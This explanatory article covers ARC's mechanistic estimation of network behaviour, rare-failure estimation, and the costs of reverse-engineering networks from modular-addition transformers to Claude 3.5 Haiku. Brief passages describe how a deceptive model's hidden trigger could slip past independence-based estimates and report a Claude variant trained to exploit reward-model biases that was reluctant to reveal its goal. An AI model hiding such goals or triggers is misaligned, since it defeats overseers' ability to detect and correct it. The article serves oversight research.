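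This obstacle illustrates why ARC, which funded the work, considers proofs unworkable for large networks. A lack of structure is very hard to prove. For instance, nobody can prove that the outputs of certain hash functions behave like random numbers, or that a gas in some formal particle model will spread across a room, although everyone expects both. The experiment is only modest evidence that proofs are unworkable for large networks, since it covers one-layer models on one task, and better proof techniques may exist. But the problem appeared in about the simplest transformer anyone could train, and there is no obvious reason it would be milder in a large one. Gross and colleagues suggest aiming for typical-case guarantees instead.

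### The presumption of independence

A heuristic explanation assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. It relies mainly on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the million errors, this gives a typical total of 1 instead of a limit of 1,000. If someone later notices that most of the signs are positive, the estimate has to change, whereas a proof would still hold.

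Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they find that an early neuron that roughly detects curves feeds into a later neuron, they conclude that the later one responds to curves. They haven't ruled out that another neuron cancels the signal, but nobody has pointed one out.

ARC has tried the approach on the same Max-of-K model. Its explanation roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' bounds.

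An estimate of this kind differs from one based on samples, as an ARC researcher illustrates with a problem about prime factors. Give a whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to estimate the average value of the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 50. The sample-based estimate is 50 divided by 1,000, or 0.05. Under the presumption of independence, the checked values are no evidence about the others, and each unchecked value is as likely to be +1 as −1. The expected total is therefore still 50, and the estimate is 50 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000005.

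If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, so the presumption is much more accurate. But if the values had a pattern that nobody had pointed out, the presumption could be far less accurate than sampling, because 1,000 checks could have revealed the pattern and the estimator would not have used that evidence.

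### Surprise accounting

ARC proposes to measure how good a heuristic explanation is by counting bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads is worth one bit. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The total includes a term for the explanation itself because each feature it describes could have been different. Without this term, someone could explain anything by listing enough coincidences.

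ARC's example is the circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases, because one half computes the opposite of the other.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

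With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so once someone notices the OR, each output carries log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Accounting for the pattern of NOT gates raises the probability of TRUE to 78.125%, because the pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance. Once someone has also matched the ANDs with the ORs, they can see that the halves are exact opposites, so TRUE is certain.

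The two parts of the total correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but they share a unit, so an overseer can add them and compare explanations by their totals. By this measure, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation exactly when no other explanation has a lower total.

ARC hopes to have a computer search for the explanation with the lowest total, and the example shows why that might be difficult. Describing the NOT gates takes 15 more bits and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the full explanation depends on that description. A search that kept only clear improvements could stop at the OR gate.

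### The matching sampling principle

An overseer who estimates a network's average behaviour needs a standard for judging whether the estimate was worth the computation. ARC's standard is random sampling, which works on any network and requires no understanding of it. ARC's matching sampling principle is the claim that a mechanistic estimate, one made without assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones, can always do at least as well as sampling.

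Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context, which can stand for the particular question the overseer wants answered. Suppose the overseer can afford N runs of the network. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π about as long as θ itself, such that G takes no longer than N runs, up to a constant factor, and

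average over c of (G − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The left-hand side is the estimator's squared error. The right-hand side is the squared error from averaging N random runs.

Without the context c, π could contain the network's average output, and G could just return it. Because there are too many contexts to list, π has to include some information about how the network works. The principle still isn't a precise conjecture, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

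A circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs illustrates why ARC believes this. The circuit outputs 1 about 49% of the time, but a rough calculation predicts 50%. Someone sampling at random would need about 10,000 runs to notice the difference. The reason for the difference might be that only ten of the inputs affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. An explanation that identifies the ten inputs lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume that the rest are evenly split. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random runs would give. This improvement is not dramatic, so ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case. It expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

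The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which leaves open whether anyone can find it. In ARC's stronger "train and explain" version, a second algorithm can also build π alongside training, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. Christiano considers this version less likely than not to be true.

In both versions, the estimator uses the explanation π without checking it. ARC considered requiring the estimator to verify π, but would then have to multiply its allowed running time by the number of parameters. For a network with a trillion parameters, the estimate would take far too long to compute.

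### Passing cumulants through a network

ARC's most developed estimator is for multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function such as ReLU to each neuron. The estimator, from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), estimates such a network's average output without running it on any input. It uses cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third- and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and are all zero if it is exactly a bell curve.

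The version that uses only means and covariances goes as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights, W. If the means are μ and the covariances Σ, the new ones are exactly Wμ and WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each neuron's value as following a bell curve with that mean and variance, and calculate its mean and variance after the activation function. Adjust the covariances with a similar formula.
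4. Repeat for each layer, and return the mean of the output.

A small example shows how assuming that a neuron's input follows a bell curve introduces error. Two neurons receive independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and apply ReLU. Each output then has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer takes twice the first output minus the second, which gives a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 5 × 0.341 = 1.704. These figures are exact apart from rounding. If this value followed a bell curve, its mean after ReLU would be 0.744, but the true mean is 0.646.

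The estimate is 15% too high because the sum of two ReLU outputs doesn't look much like a bell curve. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values, so by the central limit theorem the total is usually much closer to a bell curve. Tracking third-order and higher cumulants corrects for the remaining difference.

These corrections soon require a lot of computation. A layer of n neurons has n² covariances, n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones. With 256 neurons, that means about 17 million third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest order, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n.

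Wu and colleagues also had to treat repeated neurons separately. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't. Approximating both in the same way causes an error that persists however wide the network is. When they removed this correction and a related one, their method was no longer competitive with sampling.

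### Results on random networks

For networks with random weights, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so for a network 1,000 neurons wide their method is 1,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors. The result requires a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function, and a target error ε² no larger than about 1/n².

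Tests of the method on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide used about 17 billion random runs of each network to find the right answer. For the same number of operations, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling was better than the version of the method that tracks fourth-order cumulants.

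The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K the highest order of cumulant, and their measurements roughly agree. If the conjecture holds, doubling the depth multiplies the error by up to 16 when K is 4, whereas the error from sampling doesn't increase with depth. When timed on a graphics processor, the method still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than expected from the operation counts. Wu and colleagues blame inefficient code, which seems plausible because a small fraction of the operations took most of the time.

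ARC has since opened a contest to improve on these methods, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the current networks are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries are due by 17 October 2026. Entries may use 2⁴¹ operations per network, enough for roughly 65,000 random runs. A good result at this depth would be important because the published method is weakest on deep networks.

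### What changes when a network has been trained

All of these results are for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes them as an early step, and AIcrowd calls doing the same for trained networks "remarkably hard".

Ignoring high-order cumulants is reasonable in a random network because nothing has made them large, but training might. Suppose two quantities x and y are each +1 or −1 at random, and a third is their product, xy. All three have mean 0 and no two are correlated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat them as independent and give a probability of 1/8 that all three are +1. The true probability is 1/4, because the third is always +1 when the other two are. Third-order cumulants reveal this dependence. But if there were twenty quantities, with the last the product of the other nineteen, no cumulant below order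 twenty would reveal it, and a layer of 256 neurons has 256²⁰ cumulants of that order, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

The estimator would need an explanation that shows which of them matter. ARC has worked on a simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained. It plans to write the network's output as a polynomial in the inputs and use the coefficients as the explanation. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. But the estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from them, and in 2025 ARC had only partly worked out how to do this efficiently.

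In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar number of operations per step. One likely reason is that the method's accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights. Another is that its errors are systematic, so they keep pushing the weights in the same direction, whereas errors from random sampling tend to cancel out over many training steps.

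They expect an estimator for deeper trained networks to need a record of training to separate the structure that training added from the part of the weights that is still effectively random. Nobody has yet shown how to do this.

### Failures too rare to sample

An overseer can easily estimate a failure rate of one in a hundred by running the model a few thousand times. Estimates based on the weights would be most valuable for failures that almost never occur in tests. A model that fails once in a billion requests still fails about once a day if it receives a billion requests a day.

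If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 5% whenever p is more than about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After N runs without a failure, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. To rule out a rate of one in 10⁹, they need about 3 × 10⁹ runs without a failure.

How much computation this takes depends on what the overseer does with the result. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. Testing for a one-in-a-billion failure rate with three billion answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 5% of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ needed to train such a model. Checking the answers would add to this, but a single test is within a constant-multiple budget. Ruling out a rate of one in 10¹² would take fifty times the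 training computation. An overseer who wanted to train the model against its failure rate would need a new estimate after every change. Repeating the one-in-a-billion test at each of 100,000 training steps would take 5,000 times as much computation as the training.

A mechanistic estimate could take far fewer runs than waiting to observe a rare failure, when that failure combines more common events. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An overseer who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

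This estimate depends on the conditions really being independent. Suppose a tenth of the occasions on which each condition holds are due to the same hidden trigger, which sets off all three. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. A deceptive model might fail in this way. A mechanistic estimate is therefore reliable only if the search for structure is good enough to find such triggers. The 3/N limit doesn't have this weakness, because it holds whatever the model's mechanism, as long as the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones.

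Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by estimating how often a neuron in a random network with four hidden layers exceeds a high threshold. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities of around 2 in a million, its typical error was less than 30% of the true value. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to do as well, which is roughly 1,000 times as much computation.

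#### Why not guess zero?

A guess of zero is almost exactly right when the true probability is tiny, so estimating tiny probabilities might seem easy. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, the guess is off by only 10⁻⁹. Sampling with a million runs has a larger root-mean-square error, about 32 times the true probability. It nearly always gives an estimate of zero too, but about one time in a thousand the runs include a failure and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high.

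This objection exposes a weakness in the matching sampling principle. The principle allows a squared error of about p/N, and a guess of zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero therefore meets the standard whenever p is below 1/N, without any knowledge of the network. It fails only when N is larger than 1/p, and by then the overseer could have found the failures by sampling. An estimator that only matches sampling may therefore give an overseer no information about rare catastrophes. To be useful, it has to do substantially better than sampling, which ARC hopes will happen on trained networks but hasn't shown.

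But an overseer can't use a guess of zero, however small its absolute error. Expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the number of requests and the damage per failure, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ may be unacceptable where 10⁻¹² is fine, and a guess of zero doesn't distinguish between them. A developer also can't use it to tell which of two versions of a model is safer, or which way to change the weights. And a rate close to zero today may not stay there, as in Hilton's example of the model whose failures begin in 2032.

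The error should therefore be measured relative to the true probability, so that a guess of zero is always 100% wrong. By this measure, Wu and colleagues did better than guessing zero until the probabilities fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, neither their method nor any alternative they tried was much better than guessing zero, even though the networks were random and not designed to conceal anything.

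## What reverse-engineering has cost in practice

ARC can estimate the average output of some random networks from their weights, but it can't yet do this reliably for trained ones. People have made more progress on trained networks by studying them by hand. Since 2023, research teams have published detailed accounts of networks ranging from one with ten weights to a commercial language model. Few teams recorded how long the work took, but their results give some idea of how much effort an overseer would need.

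### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. It outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 50 + 100 gives 37. The network has about 227,000 weights. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

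The network uses trigonometry, although nothing in the training data mentions it:

1. It turns a into the angle 2πka/113 for several whole numbers k, called frequencies, and stores the sine and cosine of each angle. It does the same for b.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 if c is the right answer.
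4. It adds up the results for all the frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the network would have little room for error. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

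Nanda and colleagues checked this account and found that the first layer's weights have large components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, including the five that the rest of the network uses. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. The predicted cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores for possible answers.

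Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply, and removing everything else reduced it by 70%. So the five frequencies are enough to do the task, and most of what the account leaves out seems to be noise.

The paper says the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" but doesn't give the hours. Training, by comparison, took only about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, estimating six operations per weight per token as is usual. That is roughly a minute on a processor that does 10¹³ operations per second.

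The team also used the finished explanation to study how the network learned. The network first memorised its training examples. The trigonometric circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the error on unseen pairs stayed high. The error fell suddenly only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised.

This is encouraging for ARC's plan to record structure as training adds it, because the circuit was there well before the behaviour changed. But Nanda and colleagues could track its growth only because they had already found the five frequencies in the finished network, so an overseer watching the training live would not have known what to measure.

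An explanation of one network may also be wrong for another that does the same task. Later work by Zhong and others, summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), showed that networks can learn a different method for modular addition, nicknamed "pizza", or several methods in parallel. An overseer would have to check each new network, although this should take much less work than the first analysis.

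### Three accounts of one task

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the trigonometric account to a larger family of tasks. Its main network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to identify the one rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Rearrangements combined in this way form what mathematicians call a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

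One proposed explanation is that the network represents each of the two rearrangements as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer. It makes the comparison by calculating a trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, which is largest for the right answer. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and this method becomes the trigonometric method.

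The evidence looked about as good as it had for modular addition. Two patterns that the theory predicted accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Using only those patterns reduced the error on unseen pairs by 70%. Of the 120 dimensions available, the matrices that encode the inputs used only the 17 that belong to those two patterns.

Later that year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same model on the same task and came to "completely different conclusions". In their account, the network tracks where individual objects go.

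Suppose two neurons check whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves the object to one of five places, which the neurons represent by the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The second rearrangement fills place 5 from one of those places. The neurons take the difference between the two places' numbers, which is zero only if the places match and the object ends up in place 5. One neuron is active when the difference is positive and the other when it's negative, so both are inactive only when it's zero. Checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final places together identify the answer.

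Stander and colleagues noticed this when they plotted the inputs to the neurons and saw that almost every neuron received only a few distinct values. They tested the idea by intervening in the network. They needed extensive effort to work out why their account differed from the earlier one, and they concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

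Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had missed some of the structure. The network does contain the matrices, but they work by rearranging a small set of vectors it has learned. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set, which is why it takes only a few distinct values.

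Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested all three accounts with compact proofs, the method that Gross and colleagues had used on Max-of-K. A wrong account can weaken the guarantee such a proof gives, but can't make it false. With their own account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. With either earlier account alone, they couldn't prove anything useful.

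This is good evidence that the earlier accounts were incomplete, though a proof can also fail because nobody has found the right argument. Likewise, for the other 55% of networks, the new account may be incomplete or the proof may be too loose.

The measurements by Chughtai and colleagues were correct, but they fit more than one mechanism. The matrix account and the vector account both predict that an answer's score depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so a close match with the scores is weak evidence for one account over the other.

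Three teams needed about twenty months to get this far with a network that has only one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely. An overseer who stopped after the first paper could have predicted the network's outputs quite well but would have been wrong about what caused them.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest that it has put substantial effort into has 432 weights, and ARC hasn't fully understood it.

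ARC's standard is stricter than those of the earlier studies. ARC asks whether an explanation can be used to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. For full understanding, the total surprise must not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

The networks ARC has studied most look for the second-largest number in a list. The simplest has ten weights and reads two numbers, x and then y, so it only has to find the smaller one. A version that ARC built by hand shows the method. After reading both numbers, its two neurons hold

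ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).

If x is 3 and y is 5, these are 2 and 0, so the network answers that the first number is smaller.

The trained version does almost the same thing, but some of its weights are slightly out of balance, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC predicted this rate with a handful of operations, while estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, of which 22 come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within about one part in 2,048. ARC thinks training plausibly had to select for those 40 bits.

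ARC got this result by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the network follows a linear rule and checking the regions one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so this soon becomes impractical. For the 32-weight network, which reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to skip some of the checks. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling.

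The 432-weight network has sixteen neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. They keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one number. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out. In the list 7, 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out 9 lowers the maximum to 7, the second-largest number.

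ARC used this idea to build its own network, with 22 neurons, that is right 99% of the time. But it hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. Most of the other eleven have many more connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC knows one good way to do the task and part of what the trained network does, but it can't predict the 95.3% as efficiently as by sampling. ARC would consider that a major research breakthrough.

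Researchers have a good explanation for a network with 227,000 weights but not for one with 432. One reason is that Nanda and colleagues, who studied the larger network, didn't have to meet the standard of estimating something more efficiently than sampling. The larger network is also more repetitive. Most of its neurons compute the same formula at one of five frequencies, so one discovery explains hundreds of them. In the smaller network, each neuron that ARC has explained needed its own description.

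### One prompt at a time

For large language models, researchers have mostly tried to explain much less. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, responds to individual prompts.

Neurons in such models usually have several unrelated functions, so the team trained a replacement for them made up of 30 million features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. They then removed the less important parts, grouped related features by hand, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

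To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

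Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each attribution graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

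According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. If every attempt takes three hours, successful or not, and one in four succeeds, each success takes about twelve hours. A 3,000-word chain of reasoning is a hundred times as long as a 30-word prompt, so one attempt would take 300 hours if the work grew in proportion to length, or 30,000 hours if it grew with the number of pairs of words.

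*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that automates some of this work by showing the model a set of related prompts and grouping features by how they respond. On two circuits for naming capitals, the resulting graphs had average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. These scores roughly measure how much of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than error terms. They don't measure whether the feature labels are right, and two similar circuits are too few to show how much labour the method would save elsewhere.

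### Paying for a simpler network

A developer could instead use more compute in training to get a network that is easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

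"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) compares ordinary language models with sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well. The circuits in a sparse model were about sixteen times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

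One task is to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and their tests confirmed it. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a close fit to known cases, because the researchers used it to predict a failure that nobody had looked for.

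The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. A sparse model as capable as an ordinary one trained with 10²⁶ operations would therefore need 10²⁸ to 10²⁹. Even if this counts as a constant multiple, it is too much for a developer with competitors. Inspecting fewer outputs wouldn't help, because the extra computation is in the model itself.

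Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the overhead, but they don't think networks of this kind will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A sparse model can also help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside ordinary models, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They then changed a concept in the sparse model, such as the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make a corresponding change in the ordinary model. This shifted the ordinary model's predictions in the expected direction on two tasks, though less strongly on one.

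*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights can be explained individually in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. An overseer with these explanations would still have to work out how the weights combine to produce a behaviour.

### Aiming for less

ARC published AlgZoo during a debate over whether researchers should aim to understand networks completely or settle for partial understanding with practical uses. The effort that complete understanding has taken so far is a good argument for partial understanding, which can also be enough to find a specific problem. For instance, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of the models that scored it. This version was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked, but researchers found features related to the goal inside it.

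As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as ones that involve deception. This would take less computation than covering everything the original model does. But the overseer would have to know which inputs to include, and a model might deceive people in situations that nobody thought of.

ARC thinks researchers who aim for complete understanding have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to explain the AlgZoo networks first. This suggests that complete understanding of a large model is a long way off, though partial understanding can still be useful.

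### What these costs show about scaling

| Network | Weights | Behaviour | How much is explained | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgZoo, two numbers | 10 | Find the smaller number | Essentially all | A handful of operations for the estimate |
| AlgZoo, three numbers | 32 | Find the second-largest number | More or less all | About as many operations as sampling |
| AlgZoo, ten numbers | 432 | Find the second-largest number | Roughly 5 of 16 neurons | Substantial effort, unfinished |
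| Modular addition | About 227,000 | Add modulo 113 | 95% of the variance in scores | Significant manual effort |
| Group operations | One hidden layer | Combine two rearrangements | At least 95% accuracy proved for 45% of networks | Three teams over about 20 months |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions, not counting zeros | Three simple coding tasks | A small circuit for each | About a day per circuit, plus 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation |
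| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Responses to single prompts | Some insight for a quarter of prompts | A few hours per short prompt |

The rows can't be used to fit a trend of work against number of weights, because each has a different task and a different standard for what counts as an explanation. Researchers also tend to choose cases that look manageable, and they seldom publish the hours they spent on failures. Later teams benefit from earlier work, so anyone who studied group operations after 2023 already knew to look for something like the trigonometric method.

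Human hours are also hard to compare with a count of operations. Suppose an AI system with a trillion weights could do a researcher's daily work by processing ten million tokens. This would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 30,000 times as many as training the modular-addition network. But for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, an overseer could run six million such days of work with the computation used for training. A huge overhead on a tiny network therefore doesn't show that overseeing a large one would take too much computation, which depends on how many circuits the large network has and how much harder each one is to understand.

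Even with perfect records, the AlgZoo results couldn't show whether the time needed to explain a network grows as a steep polynomial in its size or super-polynomially. Suppose, for illustration, that the 10-weight network had taken one day to explain and the 32-weight network thirty days. A polynomial that fits both figures grows as roughly the 2.9th power of the number of weights, and predicts about 60,000 days, or 166 years, for the 432-weight network. An exponential that fits them predicts about 2 × 10²⁸ days. ARC hasn't finished explaining the 432-weight network, which is consistent with both predictions.

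#### A better experiment

A proper scaling experiment would use one task and change the size of the network gradually. ARC's second-largest-number networks would suit this, because a researcher can vary the length of the list and the number of neurons separately. Researchers would need to train several networks of each size from different random starting weights, so that one unusually easy-to-understand network didn't distort the result. They would also need to repeat the series on other tasks, some with an obvious mathematical structure and some without.

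The researchers would have to set the standard for an explanation in advance. They could require an estimate of each network's accuracy with an error no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. To guard against lucky guesses, ARC proposes adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the estimate's error over many such altered networks. The researchers could also test whether an explanation identifies which of two mechanisms produced an output, since the group-operation networks showed that a good fit to the outputs can leave this undetermined.

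Researchers would also need to count all the work, including failed attempts, finding the explanation, and using it. This would be much easier with an automated method than with people, who carry what they learn from one network to the next. If the method failed to explain a network within the time allowed, the researchers should record that time as a lower limit on the work required rather than leave the network out. They could then divide each total by the computation used to train that network.

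The most informative figure would be how much the required computation rises each time the network doubles in size. If it grows as the cube of the size, every doubling multiplies it by 8. If it grows exponentially and the first doubling multiplies it by 8, the next two multiply it by 64 and 4,096. Slower super-polynomial growth is harder to recognise. If a network of size n requires computation proportional to n raised to the power log₂ n, the amount rises by a factor of 512 when n goes from 16 to 32, and by a factor of 2,048 when n goes from 32 to 64. A researcher who saw only the first doubling could mistake this for a ninth-power polynomial.

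Several doublings would therefore be needed, and the result would still apply only to the method and the range of sizes tested. A steady factor of 8 might not hold for larger networks, and a rising factor might mean only that the method was poor.

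## Verifying a model that is only partly understood

An overseer may have to approve or reject a model long before anyone can explain it. The simplest policy is to reject whatever nobody understands. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, given while he worked at OpenAI, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The physicists can either build the accelerator and see whether it works or reject the design. If they always reject such designs, he says, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

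Waiting may not help much. By the time the physicists can follow the argument, perhaps with help from a better AI, that AI will have designs that are harder to follow. The policy is also difficult to state. Every action has some consequences that the overseer doesn't understand, so a strict reading would rule out every action.

Refusing designs that people can't understand also puts a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have equally good AI systems that each produce 100 useful designs, of which people can understand 60. A company that refuses the rest has 60 designs to sell, while a competitor that accepts them all has 100. Christiano says competition is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, but then guesses that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, because people want better technology soon.

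Building the accelerator to see whether it works is reasonable if the physicists can switch it off. Testing an action by taking it makes less sense when nobody can undo it, so the overseer needs a way to check such actions in advance.

### Letting two systems argue

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku grid. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that overseers use this difference to judge AI systems through debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows much less than they do decides which one won. Developers train both systems to win, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

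Suppose, for example, that Alice submits a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up a version number, without reading the rest of the change.

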